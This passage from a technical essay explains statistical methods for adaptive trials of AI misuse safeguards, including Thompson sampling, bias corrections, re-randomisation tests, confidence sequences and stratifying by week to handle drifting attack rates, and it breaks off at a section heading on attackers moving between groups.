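Larger online experiments have the same conflict. Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, simulated an online course with 785 students and two versions of an exercise. When the success rates were 55% and 45%, Thompson sampling put 86% of students in the better group and produced 421 correct answers, compared with 393 under equal allocation. But its power to detect the difference was 56%, compared with 80% under equal allocation. When the versions were equally good, a standard test on data from Thompson sampling reported a difference 13% of the time instead of 5%.

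Li and colleagues observe that the two aims conflict most when the difference is small, which is also when participants have least to gain from adaptation. Their alternative, TS-PostDiff, first draws a rate for each group, as in Thompson sampling. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold the experimenter chose, the software assigns the participant by an even coin toss. Otherwise, it draws again and follows Thompson sampling.

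With a threshold of 12.5 percentage points, this method had 78.5% power in the same simulation and produced 407 correct answers. This was half the gain from Thompson sampling, with almost none of its loss of power. When the true difference was 20 points, the method put 89% of students in the better group and still had over 99% power. However, its false-positive rate was 7%. For a safeguard against rare misuse, the threshold would have to be far smaller, perhaps 0.2 percentage points, and the developer would need to simulate the trial beforehand to see whether the allocation ever moved far from an equal split.

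A simpler precaution, which statisticians call clipping, is to limit the odds. If no group's share of new accounts can fall below 20%, the control group can't disappear as it did in the last stage of the honeypot trial. The limit also caps how many accounts the trial needs. In the worked example, even a constant 80:20 split would need 17,490 accounts, about half as many as a 90:10 split.

### Whom the ethical argument protects

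*Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* traces Thompson's method to a concern about "sacrificing patients" to the worse treatment. It also cites William Meurer and colleagues, who argue that many patients join a trial because they believe it aims to improve their own health. An ordinary randomised trial doesn't have that aim, but they argue that adaptive allocation would make the belief partly true.

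Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, replies that this is only a partial answer. If researchers must be indifferent between the treatments to justify randomising anyone, evidence favouring one removes the justification, and shifting the odds still leaves some patients with the treatment that looks worse. Sim adds that the argument for adaptive allocation rests on total harms and benefits across the group. A patient who gets the worse treatment is no better off for having had a 10% chance of getting it instead of 50%.

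This second objection is weaker in a safeguard trial, because most of the people at risk are outside the trial and researchers have no duty to give each scammer the safeguard most likely to block them. Potential victims have an interest in reducing total misuse, both during and after the trial.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, find adaptive allocation most attractive for rare diseases, where the participants may be a large share of all the patients who will ever need the treatment. In a trial on a popular AI service, the participants are usually a very small share of the accounts the result will affect. Suppose a trial enrols 9,340 accounts, a million more eligible accounts arrive later, and the safeguard halves misuse from 1.0%. Correctly deciding to adopt the safeguard prevents about 5,000 misuses among the later accounts, while leaving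 the control group without it during the trial adds only 23.

### Comparing several safeguards

Adaptive allocation is more useful when a developer wants to compare several candidate safeguards, because it can move accounts away from those that do badly and still keep a good-sized control group. Villar and colleagues include a rule like this, in which the control group's share never falls below what it would be under equal allocation. With four candidates, the control group gets at least 20% of accounts, and the rule divides the rest among the candidates according to their results.

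The evidence from simulations is mixed. Robertson and colleagues cite one set of simulations with five groups, in which common adaptive methods were much less likely than equal allocation to identify the superior treatments. They also cite two studies in which adaptive allocation had more power than designs that drop losing treatments at planned analyses, provided that only one treatment worked. A developer with four untested classifiers may well have only one that works. But if it expects most of them to work about equally well, it has little to gain from moving accounts between them.

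## Testing and estimating the effect from adaptively allocated data

The analysis can go wrong even if the developer has measured every outcome correctly and all three assumptions hold: the safeguard stayed the same, accounts did not affect one another, and late arrivals resembled early ones. This is because an ordinary comparison of two misuse rates assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its outcomes, whereas response-adaptive allocation sets the size partly on the basis of those outcomes.

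### Why the group averages are biased

In a hypothetical trial of three accounts, the safeguard has no effect, so each account has a 50% chance of succeeding at misuse in either group. The developer randomly assigns one of the first two accounts to each group, then assigns the third by drawing from the urn used in the first ECMO trial, counting a failed attempt as a survival and a successful misuse as a death. If only the control account succeeds, three of the four balls in the urn would assign the third account to the safeguard group.

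| Who succeeds among the first two | Chance that the third account joins the safeguard group | Average misuse rate recorded in the safeguard group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 12.5% |
| Control account only | 75% | 18.75% |
| Safeguarded account only | 25% | 93.75% |
| Both | 50% | 87.5% |

The four rows are equally likely, and their average is 53.1%, although the true rate is 50%. If the safeguard group starts with a failed attempt, a third account often joins and pulls the recorded rate up towards the truth. A third account is less likely to join after a successful misuse, so a rate that starts too high is corrected less often than one that starts too low.

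Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, derive a formula for the size of this bias. Let N be the number of accounts in a group, p the group's true misuse rate and p̂ the recorded one. Each new account has a probability p of misuse whatever happened before, so the expected number of misuses, E(N × p̂), equals p × E(N). By the definition of covariance, E(N × p̂) also equals Cov(N, p̂) + E(N) × E(p̂). Setting the two equal gives:

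bias = E(p̂) − p = −Cov(N, p̂) / E(N)

In the three-account trial, the safeguard group has 1.5 accounts on average and the covariance is −0.047, which gives a bias of 3.1 percentage points.

Adaptive allocation makes a treatment look worse than it is, on average, whether the trial counts successes or misuses. Medical trials usually count successes and assign more people to the group with the higher success rate. A group's size and its recorded success rate then have a positive covariance, which biases the recorded rate downward. A safeguard trial counts misuses and assigns more people to the group with the lower misuse rate, so the covariance is negative and the recorded rate is biased upward.

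The developer mainly wants the difference between the groups, and the two groups' biases partly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. In the three-account trial, each group's bias is p(1 − p)/8, where p is the group's true rate. With true rates of 50% for control and 25% for the safeguard, the trial overstates the reduction by 0.8 points on average. With rates of 80% and 50%, it understates the reduction by 1.1 points on average.

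In larger trials the bias is usually tiny. Suppose the true misuse rates are 1.0% and 0.5%, and the first stage has 1,000 accounts in each group. The developer then splits another 2,000 accounts 80:20 in favour of the group with fewer misuses, or evenly after a tie. The recorded rates average about 1.013% and 0.508%, which exaggerates the reduction by 0.005 percentage points. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.3 points, some 60 times the bias.

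Stopping a trial early can distort the estimate more. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that the recorded success rate is too low on average under many common allocation rules. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, object that this result could mislead practitioners because it applies only to a group chosen in advance in a trial of fixed length. If researchers stop when a treatment looks good, or report only the treatment that looks best, they tend to overestimate its success.

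One of their examples alternates between two groups and stops at the first success in the first group. If the first group's safeguard stops half of all attempts, its recorded stopping rate under this rule would average 69%. Choosing a winner also leads to overestimation. If a developer tests four equally good safeguards with equal precision, the best-looking one will appear better than it is by about one standard error on average.

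### When an ordinary test is good enough

The simplest remedy is to run a large trial, limit the odds of assignment to each group and use an ordinary test. According to Robertson and colleagues, this works for many adaptive rules if each group's share of participants settles at a value strictly between 0% and 100%. Limiting the odds can guarantee that this condition is met.

The necessary trial size depends on the allocation rule. Robertson and colleagues consider 50 to 100 patients sufficient for the doubly adaptive biased coin design. They also cite simulations of 100-patient trials with equally good treatments. The false-positive rate was just above 5% for the rule that minimises failures, but about 9% for Thall and Wathen's damped rule.

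Some rules do far worse in small trials. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2025) cite a false-positive rate of up to 82.2% for a rule targeting Neyman allocation with 50 participants, in *A computational method for type I error rate control*. A likely reason is that, as in the honeypot trial, a group with no events gets few further participants, and the test then treats that group's rate of zero as almost certain.

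Such zeros are common when misuse is rare. At a true misuse rate of 0.5%, a group of 200 accounts has a 37% chance of showing no misuse. A safeguard trial with thousands of accounts may therefore behave like a small medical trial.

Baas and colleagues replace the large-sample approximation with exact tests, which add up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the one observed. Their method can handle trials of up to 1,000 participants, up from about 100 before. That would be enough for the earlier example of 385 determined misusers, but not for a trial of 9,340 ordinary accounts.

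A Bayesian analysis needs no correction for the changing allocation odds. As Bowden and Trippa show, the odds depend only on data already observed, so they drop out of the calculation that updates beliefs about the misuse rates. But a Bayesian analysis doesn't by itself limit how often the developer would adopt a useless safeguard, so the developer still needs to check the trial's false-positive rate.

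### Weighting each outcome by the odds of assignment

Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias by giving more weight to accounts that were unlikely to be assigned to their group. For each misuse in a group, the developer divides 1 by the account's probability of being assigned to that group, then adds up the results and divides by the number of accounts in the whole trial. If an account had a 20% chance of being assigned to the control group, its misuse counts five times, because on average four similar accounts went to the other group for each one in the control group.

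In the three-account trial, the weighted estimate averages exactly 50%, but a single estimate can exceed 100%. Suppose misuse succeeds on the safeguarded account but not on the control account. The third account is then unlikely to join the safeguard group, but suppose it does and misuse succeeds there too. The first success counts as two and the second as four, so the estimated rate is 6/3, or 200%. Dividing by the sum of the group's weights instead of the number of accounts keeps the estimate at or below 100% but reintroduces a little bias.

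Low odds also make the estimate less precise. Suppose a trial has two stages of 2,000 accounts each and splits the first stage evenly. Assuming misuse is rare, the table compares the control group's size with the size that would give the same precision without weighting.

| Control share in the second stage | Accounts in the control group | Equivalent number after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
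| 20% | 1,400 | 1,143 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 667 |
| 1% | 1,020 | 78 |

With a 1% share, each second-stage misuse in the control group counts as 100, so one or two such accounts could decide the result.

Bowden and Trippa found the same problem in simulations. In a 25-patient trial with the urn rule, the version of weighting that divides by the sum of the weights had little bias and was about as accurate as a plain average. In a 140-patient design with four treatments, the odds of assignment to a poor treatment could approach zero after about 60 patients, and weighting was generally less accurate than a plain average.

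Their alternative, Rao–Blackwellisation, averages the weighted estimate over the orders in which the same results could have arrived, accounting for how likely each order was. It was unbiased and more accurate than the other two methods in the four-treatment design, but it takes a lot of computing. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, a 2021 review, found very little literature on estimation after response-adaptive trials.

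Newer theory makes weighting more widely usable. In *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, Li and Zhao (2026) treat each participant's potential outcomes as fixed, so only the assignment is random. They prove that weighted estimates are unbiased even when participants differ systematically over time. Ordinary confidence intervals are also valid in large samples, provided that the lowest assignment odds don't shrink too fast and the odds either settle down or depend only on recent participants. *CBARA* (2026) extends the large-sample result to a rule that also balances participants' characteristics between the groups.

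Li and Zhao also study a version that predicts each outcome from earlier data and weights only the prediction error. The gain would be small when misuse is rare. Suppose a risk score flags a tenth of accounts, and the misuse rate is 5.5% among those and 0.5% among the rest. This score would be very useful to an investigator, but it would explain only about 2% of the variation in outcomes.

### Re-randomisation tests

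A re-randomisation test asks how often the allocation rule alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. It starts from the assumption that the safeguard changed no account's outcome. The developer then follows these steps:

1. Choose a measure of the effect before the trial, such as the difference in misuse rates, and calculate it from the real data.
2. Keep every account's outcome and place in the order of arrival, but erase its group.
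3. Assign the first stage again at random, using the original odds.
4. Apply the allocation rule to the new first-stage groups to get new odds for the second stage, then continue in the same way to the end of the trial.
5. Calculate the measure for this re-run.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. The p-value is the share of re-runs with a result at least as extreme as the real one.

The re-runs must copy the real trial closely. If the developer assigned linked accounts as a cluster, the software must reassign them as a cluster. If some outcomes arrived after an interim analysis, the re-run must leave them out of that analysis too.

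In the first ECMO trial, the first baby received ECMO and survived, the second received conventional treatment and died, and the next ten received ECMO and survived. If each baby's outcome is held fixed, the urn rule produces the same assignments with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13, which is 1/26, or 3.8%. This calculation assumes that the trial was planned for 12 babies.

If the measure is the difference in death rates, no other assignment favours ECMO as strongly, so the one-sided p-value is 3.8%. If the measure is the number of survivors who received ECMO, giving ECMO to all 12 babies would be just as extreme, and the p-value rises to 5.1%. Researchers should choose the measure in advance because that choice decides whether the p-value falls below 5%.

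Robertson and colleagues report that the test controls the false-positive rate for all response-adaptive rules under general conditions, and that 15,000 re-runs are enough even for very small p-values. With that many re-runs, a p-value of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The test remains valid if misuse rates drift for reasons unrelated to the trial, but not if attackers react to the assignments, because their outcomes would then differ between re-runs.

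The test's main drawback is reduced power, especially when the allocation odds vary a lot. A rule that responds strongly to early results can produce large imbalances in the re-runs as well, so a real difference stands out less. The test also gives only a p-value, so the developer needs another method to estimate how much misuse the safeguard prevented.

### Simulating the false-positive rate

A developer can also simulate thousands of trials with the same misuse rate in both groups, using the planned allocation rule, stages and test. If more than 5% of them give a significant result, the developer makes the significance threshold stricter and simulates again.

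In the simulated online course described earlier, an ordinary test on data from Thompson sampling had a false-positive rate of 13%. If the test statistic was roughly bell-shaped, lowering the rate to 5% would require raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.5 standard errors, which would reduce power further.

Robertson and colleagues warn that this method offers no guarantee outside the simulated conditions. A threshold that works at a misuse rate of 1% may fail at 0.1%, where many stages would have no misuses. The developer should therefore simulate the full range of plausible rates and use the strictest threshold that any of them requires.

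### Looking at the results more than once

Each interim analysis adds another chance of wrongly concluding that a useless safeguard works. With fixed equal allocation, testing at the 5% level at each of five evenly spaced analyses gives an overall false-positive rate of about 14%. If the developer plans exactly five analyses, a threshold of 2.41 standard errors at each one brings the overall rate back to 5%. An unplanned sixth analysis would raise it above 5%.

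A confidence sequence lets the developer check the results after every account and stop the trial for any reason. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect up to that point.

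Ham, Bojinov and colleagues (2023), in *Design-Based Inference for Multi-arm Bandits*, build such a sequence from the weighted estimates. After t accounts, the interval extends on either side of the estimated difference by:

(1/t) × √[(S + 1/η²) × ln((Sη² + 1)/α²)]

Here α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence, and η is a constant the developer sets in advance to make the intervals narrowest at a chosen point. For yes-or-no outcomes, S is the sum, over all misuses, of 1 divided by the squared probability of the account's assignment. With an even split, each misuse adds 4 to S.

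The earlier trial of 9,340 accounts would record about 70 misuses, so S would be about 280. An ordinary interval would extend 0.35 percentage points either side of the estimate. With five planned analyses at the higher threshold, the interval would extend 0.43 points, and a well-tuned confidence sequence would extend 0.54. Since the true reduction is 0.5 points, the sequence would often include zero. By about 11,000 accounts, the sequence would have excluded zero in at least half of such trials.

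The choice of η matters more than usual when misuse is rare. A common formula sets η from the expected number of participants. For 10,000 accounts, it gives η = 0.028 and an interval of ±1.05 points. Replacing the number of accounts with the expected value of S, which is 280, gives η = 0.17 and the interval of ±0.54 points above.

Ham and colleagues assume that outcomes are bounded, that the total variance keeps growing, and that no group's chance of assignment reaches 0% or 100%. Their formula is a large-sample approximation. They tested it in 1,000 simulated trials with success rates of 15% and 27%. After 700 participants, an ordinary confidence interval excluded zero in 92% of trials. The confidence sequence was about 60% wider, but it excluded zero after 580 participants on average. In 95% of trials, the sequence contained the true difference at every check after the first ten participants.

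If the developer can commit to a schedule, planned analyses give narrower intervals than a confidence sequence. A confidence sequence is more useful when the developer may need to stop the trial at short notice, for example because misuse in the control group turns out to be more harmful than expected.

### Mixing an adaptive rule with a coin toss

Thompson sampling can push a group's odds so close to zero that the method of Ham and colleagues no longer works. Liang and Bojinov (2024), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, solve this by changing the allocation. For each account, their mixture design uses an even coin toss with probability δ and the adaptive rule otherwise:

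chance of getting the safeguard = δ/2 + (1 − δ) × (chance under the adaptive rule)

The developer can let δ shrink during the trial, but more slowly than 1 divided by the fourth root of the number of accounts. The fastest decrease that Liang and Bojinov recommend sets δ to 1/t^0.24 for the t-th account. After 10,000 accounts, the developer still assigns 11% of accounts by coin toss, so each account has at least a 5.5% chance of being assigned to either group. If the adaptive rule alone would by then give everyone the safeguard, and the safeguard cuts misuse from 1.0% to 0.5%, the mixture results in about one extra misuse per 3,650 accounts.

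A version for trials run in stages keeps δ constant within each stage. Liang and Bojinov prove that the intervals shrink around the true average effect. If that effect settles at any value other than zero, the sequence will eventually exclude zero, though this could take far more accounts than the developer has. The proof assumes no interference, a single version of the treatment, and a total variance that grows at least in proportion to the number of participants.

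They compared the mixture design with plain Thompson sampling and an even coin toss across 10,000 participants. When the treatments differed, the intervals from Thompson sampling missed the true effect too often, and in many trials they never excluded zero. The mixture design reached the target coverage with intervals almost as narrow as the coin toss's, and its average success rate approached that of Thompson sampling.

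These results are weaker evidence for the guarantee than they appear. Liang and Bojinov measured the share of time points at which the interval contained the true effect, but the guarantee requires every interval in a trial to contain it. A trial whose intervals missed the effect at 5% of time points would score 95% coverage despite breaking the guarantee. Liang and Bojinov also simulated only 100 trials per setting, and they used success rates between 20% and 80%, so a developer studying misuse rates near 1% would need new simulations.

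Molitor and Gold (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, improve the mixture design in two ways. The first is to use participants' characteristics to predict outcomes, which narrowed the confidence sequences by up to 60% in simulations. They report similar gains from replaying data from a 32,000-person study of political hostility. That study measured hostility both before and after the treatment, and an earlier score can predict a later one well. Rare misuse is much harder to predict, as the risk-score example showed. With 1,000 participants or fewer, adjusting for many irrelevant characteristics could also widen the intervals.

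The second change assigns more participants to groups that still have too little data for a clear result. In simulations, trials with this change missed far fewer real effects. It could help a developer comparing several safeguards, but the drawback is that more accounts would be assigned to safeguards that already look worse.

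## Allowing for attack rates that drift during the trial

In a trial lasting several weeks, late arrivals will rarely resemble early ones. A news story can prompt a wave of attempts, an automated campaign can start and stop within days, and misuse may follow a weekly cycle. A new model may also be easier or harder to misuse. In OpenAI's measurements, for example, the rate of replies that broke the policy on violent wrongdoing more than halved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

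The developer can also cause drift. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (Chandereng and Chappell, 2019) lists new diagnostic methods and changes to the entry criteria among the causes of drift in medical trials. Retraining the detector that enrols accounts would have the same effect in a safeguard trial.

These changes affect both groups alike, and none is a response to the safeguard. Drift cancels out of the comparison if the odds of assignment stay constant, because each group then gets the same mix of early and late accounts, but not if the odds change.

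### A useless safeguard that appears to work

Suppose 10,000 eligible accounts arrive each week and the safeguard has no effect. Misuse falls from 2.0% of accounts to 0.5% over four weeks for some outside reason, while the safeguard group's share of new accounts rises from 50% to 90%. The table gives the expected number of misuses.

| Week | Misuse rate in both groups | Safeguard group: misuses / accounts | Control group: misuses / accounts |
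|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 100 / 5,000 | 100 / 5,000 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 105 / 7,000 | 45 / 3,000 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 80 / 8,000 | 20 / 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 45 / 9,000 | 5 / 1,000 |
| All | | 330 / 29,000 (1.14%) | 170 / 11,000 (1.55%) |

A developer who pools the four weeks will find a 26% reduction in misuse, about three standard errors from zero. This difference of 0.4 percentage points comes entirely from when the accounts arrived. The average safeguarded account arrived 0.8 weeks later than the average control account, and misuse was falling by 0.5 percentage points a week, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points.

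If misuse instead rises from 0.5% to 2.0% and the odds change in the same way, the pooled data show a 43% increase. Under the same trends, a safeguard that halves misuse would appear to cut it by 63% when misuse is falling and by 29% when it is rising.

Comparing the groups within each week gives a difference of zero in both cases. This method compares each safeguarded account only with concurrent controls, which are control accounts observed in the same period. The honeypot trial could not have done this for its last stage, which had no control servers.

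Drift can also affect the odds. Suppose a safeguard is useless but, by chance, its group has seven fewer misuses than the control group in the first week. Thompson sampling would then give the safeguard group about 70% of the second week's accounts. If misuse is falling, more of that group's accounts come from later weeks, when misuse is rarer, which makes the safeguard look even better. With the numbers in the table, the pooled rates after three weeks are 1.43% for the safeguard group and 1.65% for the control group, and Thompson sampling would assign about 93% of the fourth week's accounts to the safeguard.

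Rising misuse has the opposite effect. More of the favoured group's accounts come from the weeks with more misuse, so the group starts to look worse, and a rule that uses pooled data would shift the odds back towards the other group. After three weeks of the reversed example, the rule would give the safeguard group only about 3% of new accounts. The 43% error is therefore more likely when the developer sets the odds in advance, as in a gradual rollout.

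### How much drift it takes

Villar and colleagues measured how often drift produces false positives under different allocation rules. They simulated 5,000 trials for each setting, each with 100 participants in groups of 10 or 20. Every treatment had the same success rate, which started at 30% and rose by 0 to 24 percentage points over the trial. A rise in treatment success corresponds to a fall in misuse, so these trends reinforce any early shift in the odds.

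Robertson and colleagues give the results for two treatments and groups of ten:

| Allocation rule | False-positive rate with no trend | With a 24-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest failures at fixed precision | just above 5% | just above 5% |
| Damped Thompson sampling, c rising to 1/2 | about 9% | almost 15% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 5% | almost 25% |

Equal allocation kept the false-positive rate at 5% whatever the trend. The forward-looking Gittins index is the most aggressive of these rules. It accounts for what researchers could learn from each assignment about treating later participants, and it can stop using a treatment altogether. Its false-positive rate was 5% without drift only because Villar and colleagues had adjusted the test's threshold. Calibrating a test by simulation therefore does not protect against a trend that the simulations left out.

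The rule that minimises failures is almost immune because it hardly moves the odds when the two success rates are equal.

Villar and colleagues conclude that drift is a serious concern only when it changes the outcome probability by more than about 25%. That threshold comes from small trials, in which random variation hides a modest bias. Suppose misuse falls by a quarter over four weeks, from 1.40% to 1.05%, and the odds change as in the first table. The pooled difference is then wrong by about 0.10 percentage points. That is 0.8 standard errors with 40,000 accounts but 2.5 with 400,000, because a larger sample reduces the random error but not the bias.

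Surges cause the same problem as steady trends. *COVID-19 pandemic surges can induce bias in trials using response adaptive randomization* (Yarnell, Fowler and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to study the surges that medical researchers faced during the pandemic.

### Comparing within periods

A stratified analysis divides the trial into periods, compares the groups within each one and combines the results. A new period must start whenever the odds of assignment to each group change. Attack rates can then drift within a period without biasing the comparison. For example, if a new model comes out on a Wednesday and the odds change only on Mondays, both groups have the same mix of accounts from before and after the release.

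Chandereng and Chappell use the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the misuses in one group with the number expected if the treatment made no difference. In the first example, the developer would expect the safeguard group to have 50% of the first week's 200 misuses, 70% of the second week's 150, 80% of the third week's 100 and 90% of the fourth week's 50. These add up to 330, the number in the table, so the test finds no effect.

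To estimate the size of the effect, Chandereng and Chappell average the differences from each period, with weights proportional to:

n₁ × n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of accounts in the two groups during that period. The first week has a weight of 2,500, compared with only 900 for the fourth, which has few controls. The fourth week's weight could never exceed 1,000, the number of controls, however many safeguarded accounts the developer added.

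The weights add up to 7,100, compared with 10,000 if every week had an even split. The 40,000 accounts therefore provide about as much information as 28,400 split evenly. Most of this loss comes from the uneven allocation rather than the stratification. Without drift, the developer could safely pool the weeks, and the same accounts would be equivalent to 31,900 split evenly.

The weighted average can mislead if the safeguard prevents a fixed proportion of misuse. Suppose it halves misuse every week while the underlying rate falls from 2.0% to 0.5%. The reduction shrinks from 1.0 percentage point to 0.25, so the average reduction depends on how the weeks are weighted. The weights above give 0.72 points, but the true average over all the accounts is 0.625. Estimating the ratio of the two misuse rates within each week avoids this problem, because the ratio is one half throughout.

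Shorter periods allow the odds to change more often, but they waste data, because a period in which every account lands in the same group contributes nothing to the comparison. That happens half the time with two accounts per period and even odds, and 12% of the time with 20 accounts and a 10% control share. Chandereng and Chappell recommend large blocks, finding that they balance precision well with giving more participants the better treatment.

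In earlier simulations cited by Villar and colleagues, Karrison and colleagues found an "unacceptably high" false-positive rate when success rates rose by 12 percentage points during a trial with three interim analyses. Stratifying by stage removed the excess false positives. Robertson and colleagues cite other work in which stratification increased both the number of patients a trial needed and the chance that patients received the worse treatment.

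Stratifying by week corrects for a surge from an automated campaign if the operator's accounts are spread across both groups. But if the developer has linked those accounts and assigned them as a unit, they raise only one group's misuse rate that week, so the analysis still has to allow for clusters.

### Keeping enough concurrent controls

Each period's precision depends heavily on its smaller group, so the developer should limit how far the control group's share can fall. Villar and colleagues' protected rule for trials of several treatments guarantees the control group at least an equal share, and drift did not inflate the rule's false-positive rate in their simulations.

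The protection also improved power. In one set of three-arm trials with 200 participants, one new treatment raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points while the mix of patients changed. The protected rule detected the improvement in 77% of trials, compared with 70% for equal allocation and 37% for the unprotected Gittins rule. It averaged 126 successes, compared with 117 for equal allocation and 135 for the unprotected rule. The guide *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* similarly suggests that trials with several treatments and a common control may do best with a fairly high, fixed control share and adaptive allocation among the treatments.

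Protecting the control group's share doesn't make pooling safe in a large trial. Suppose that share stays at one third while an ineffective safeguard's share rises steadily from one third to two thirds. If the misuse rate falls from 2.0% to 0.5% over the same period, the safeguard will appear to reduce misuse by 11% in the pooled data.

With only one safeguard, the same protection would keep the control share at 50% or more, so assignment could never favour the safeguard. A developer who wants some adaptation needs a weaker limit, such as a minimum of 20%. Another option, proposed by Gao, Gajewski and colleagues (2022) in *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients*, is to average the adaptive share with 50%. If the adaptive rule would give a group 90%, the group gets 70%.

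The next table applies these limits to the first example. The last column gives the size of an evenly split trial that would be equally precise when the developer makes comparisons within each week. This calculation ignores changes in the variance of the outcomes.

| Safeguard share in weeks 1 to 4 | False reduction if pooled | Equivalent accounts, compared within weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0% | 40,000 |
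| 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% (averaged with 50%) | 13% | 37,100 |
| 50%, 70%, 80%, 80% (at least 20% controls) | 20% | 31,200 |
| 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% (no limit) | 26% | 28,400 |
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 0% | 25,600 |

A constant 80:20 split is unaffected by drift but is the least precise of the five. Averaging the allocation with 50% keeps most of the precision, but the developer still has to compare the arms within each week to avoid the false reduction.

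### Re-randomising or modelling the trend

The re-randomisation test described earlier remains valid whatever the timing or shape of the drift, because its re-runs contain the same drift as the real data. When Villar and colleagues applied the test to the Gittins rule, with 500 re-runs per trial, its false-positive rate stayed between 4.4% and 4.8% for trends of up to 24 points.

The loss of power was large. With 150 participants, success rates of 30% and 70%, and no drift, the re-randomisation test had 61% power, compared with 81% for an ordinary test adjusted for the Gittins rule and 99% for a trial with equal allocation. Under the strongest trend, the ordinary test's apparent power rose to 98%, but only because drift exaggerated the difference between the treatments. The adaptive trial did give about 87% of participants the better treatment.

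The alternative is to estimate the trend as part of the analysis. Villar and colleagues added a term for time to a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. With a trend of 16 points, the added term gave the Gittins rule about 74% power, compared with 60% for the re-randomisation test. The extra power depends on modelling the trend's shape correctly, and a straight line would fit a gradual decline in misuse but not a three-day campaign.

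Rare outcomes can also make the regression unstable. If a group has few accounts and none of them succeeds at misuse, the best-fitting effect is infinitely large, a problem called separation. Firth's method, a standard correction, keeps the estimates finite. In the simulations, it raised the Gittins rule's false-positive rate from 1.4% to 4.6%, close to the intended 5%.

The developer shouldn't wait for a significant test result before adjusting for drift, because the test often misses severe drift. In simulated trials of 100 participants with a 24-point trend, the regression detected the trend 40% of the time under equal allocation and 18% under the Gittins rule.

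If drift comes from a changing mix of participants, recording their characteristics and adjusting for them can help. Villar and colleagues simulated trials with two types of patient, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance. The first type rose from half of new arrivals to 95% during the trial. Under the Gittins rule, adjusting for the type of patient reduced the false-positive rate from about 17% to 6%. A developer could likewise adjust for whether an account is new or established, provided the assigned safeguard can't change that status.

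Gao and colleagues use a more flexible model, which estimates a separate level for each period and pulls the estimates for neighbouring periods towards each other. They simulated a 10,000-patient stroke trial with interim analyses after every 2,500 patients. The odds of a good outcome fell by about half during the trial. They report a "huge inflation" in false positives when adaptive allocation was used without a drift term, while adding the term kept the false-positive rate below 7%. They expect the model to handle other gradual changes too, but they tested only a linear trend on the log-odds scale.

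All these corrections are made after assignment, so they can't undo allocation odds that drift has already distorted. Robertson and colleagues describe an allocation rule that sets the odds using a model with a time trend. The rule controlled the false-positive rate and reduced bias, but again lowered power.

### Waiting for the conditions that matter

Even a rule that corrects for the time of each outcome can shift allocation too early. Suppose a developer is comparing safeguards A and B. With A, the misuse rate is 0.6% on weekdays and 1.6% at weekends, when a more determined group of attackers is active. With B, it is 0.8% every day. If traffic is equal each day, A averages 0.89% over a week, so B is better. But a trial that starts on Monday will favour A until Friday night, however many accounts it enrols.

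The developer has to wait because the difference between the safeguards depends on the day. If weekends had raised misuse equally under both, Monday's comparison would have been a fair guide to the whole week. Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, formalise this with attainable precision, the precision an experimenter could have reached by giving every participant so far the same treatment. When days arrive in order, attainable precision grows slowly at first and jumps as each new day begins, because an experimenter cannot learn how a treatment performs on Sunday from Monday's data alone. If participants from different days arrived in random order, it would grow steadily from the start.

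Qin and Russo simulated a shop that tests several prices on 100 customers a day for a week and then adopts one permanently. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignored the day when assigning prices, often failed to find the best price. The final analysis did account for the day, so the failure came from the assignments, which had moved customers away from some prices before the shop had enough data on them.

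An alternative, deconfounded Thompson sampling, assigns each option with the probability that it is best on average over all relevant conditions, including those that haven't occurred yet. On Friday night, uncertainty about the weekend would keep both safeguards in use. In the simulated shop, this rule chose a price about as well as equal allocation and lost less profit during the week.

A rule that allows for differences between days can still fail. Qin and Russo give an example with two options, two days and no random error, where trying each option once on each day would reveal everything. One common type of rule picks the option with the highest plausible average performance. On the first day, uncertainty about the second day keeps one option's highest plausible average above the other's, so the rule picks that option every time. The experiment then never shows how the other option performs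 on the first day, even if it runs for longer. Thompson sampling avoids this because it keeps choosing at random while either option could still be best.

A simple precaution in a safeguard trial is to keep the assignment odds even, or nearly even, for at least the first full week. The developer can then use deconfounded Thompson sampling, but has to specify which conditions matter and how common each will be after the trial. Weekdays and weekends are easy to list, but the next model release may bring conditions that nobody anticipated. Qin and Russo's guarantees also assume that outcomes are normally distributed, which describes rare misuse poorly, and that assignments can't influence the conditions. Attackers who change their behaviour in response to the safeguard would break that last assumption.

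## Dealing with attackers who share methods or move between groups

Comparing safeguarded accounts with concurrent controls corrects for drift, because outside events affect both groups alike. The correction fails when the safeguard changes what happens in the control group, for example by driving blocked attackers to accounts that don't have it. This interference can make the estimated effect depend on the share of accounts that have the safeguard, which a response-adaptive rule keeps changing.

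### Routes between the groups

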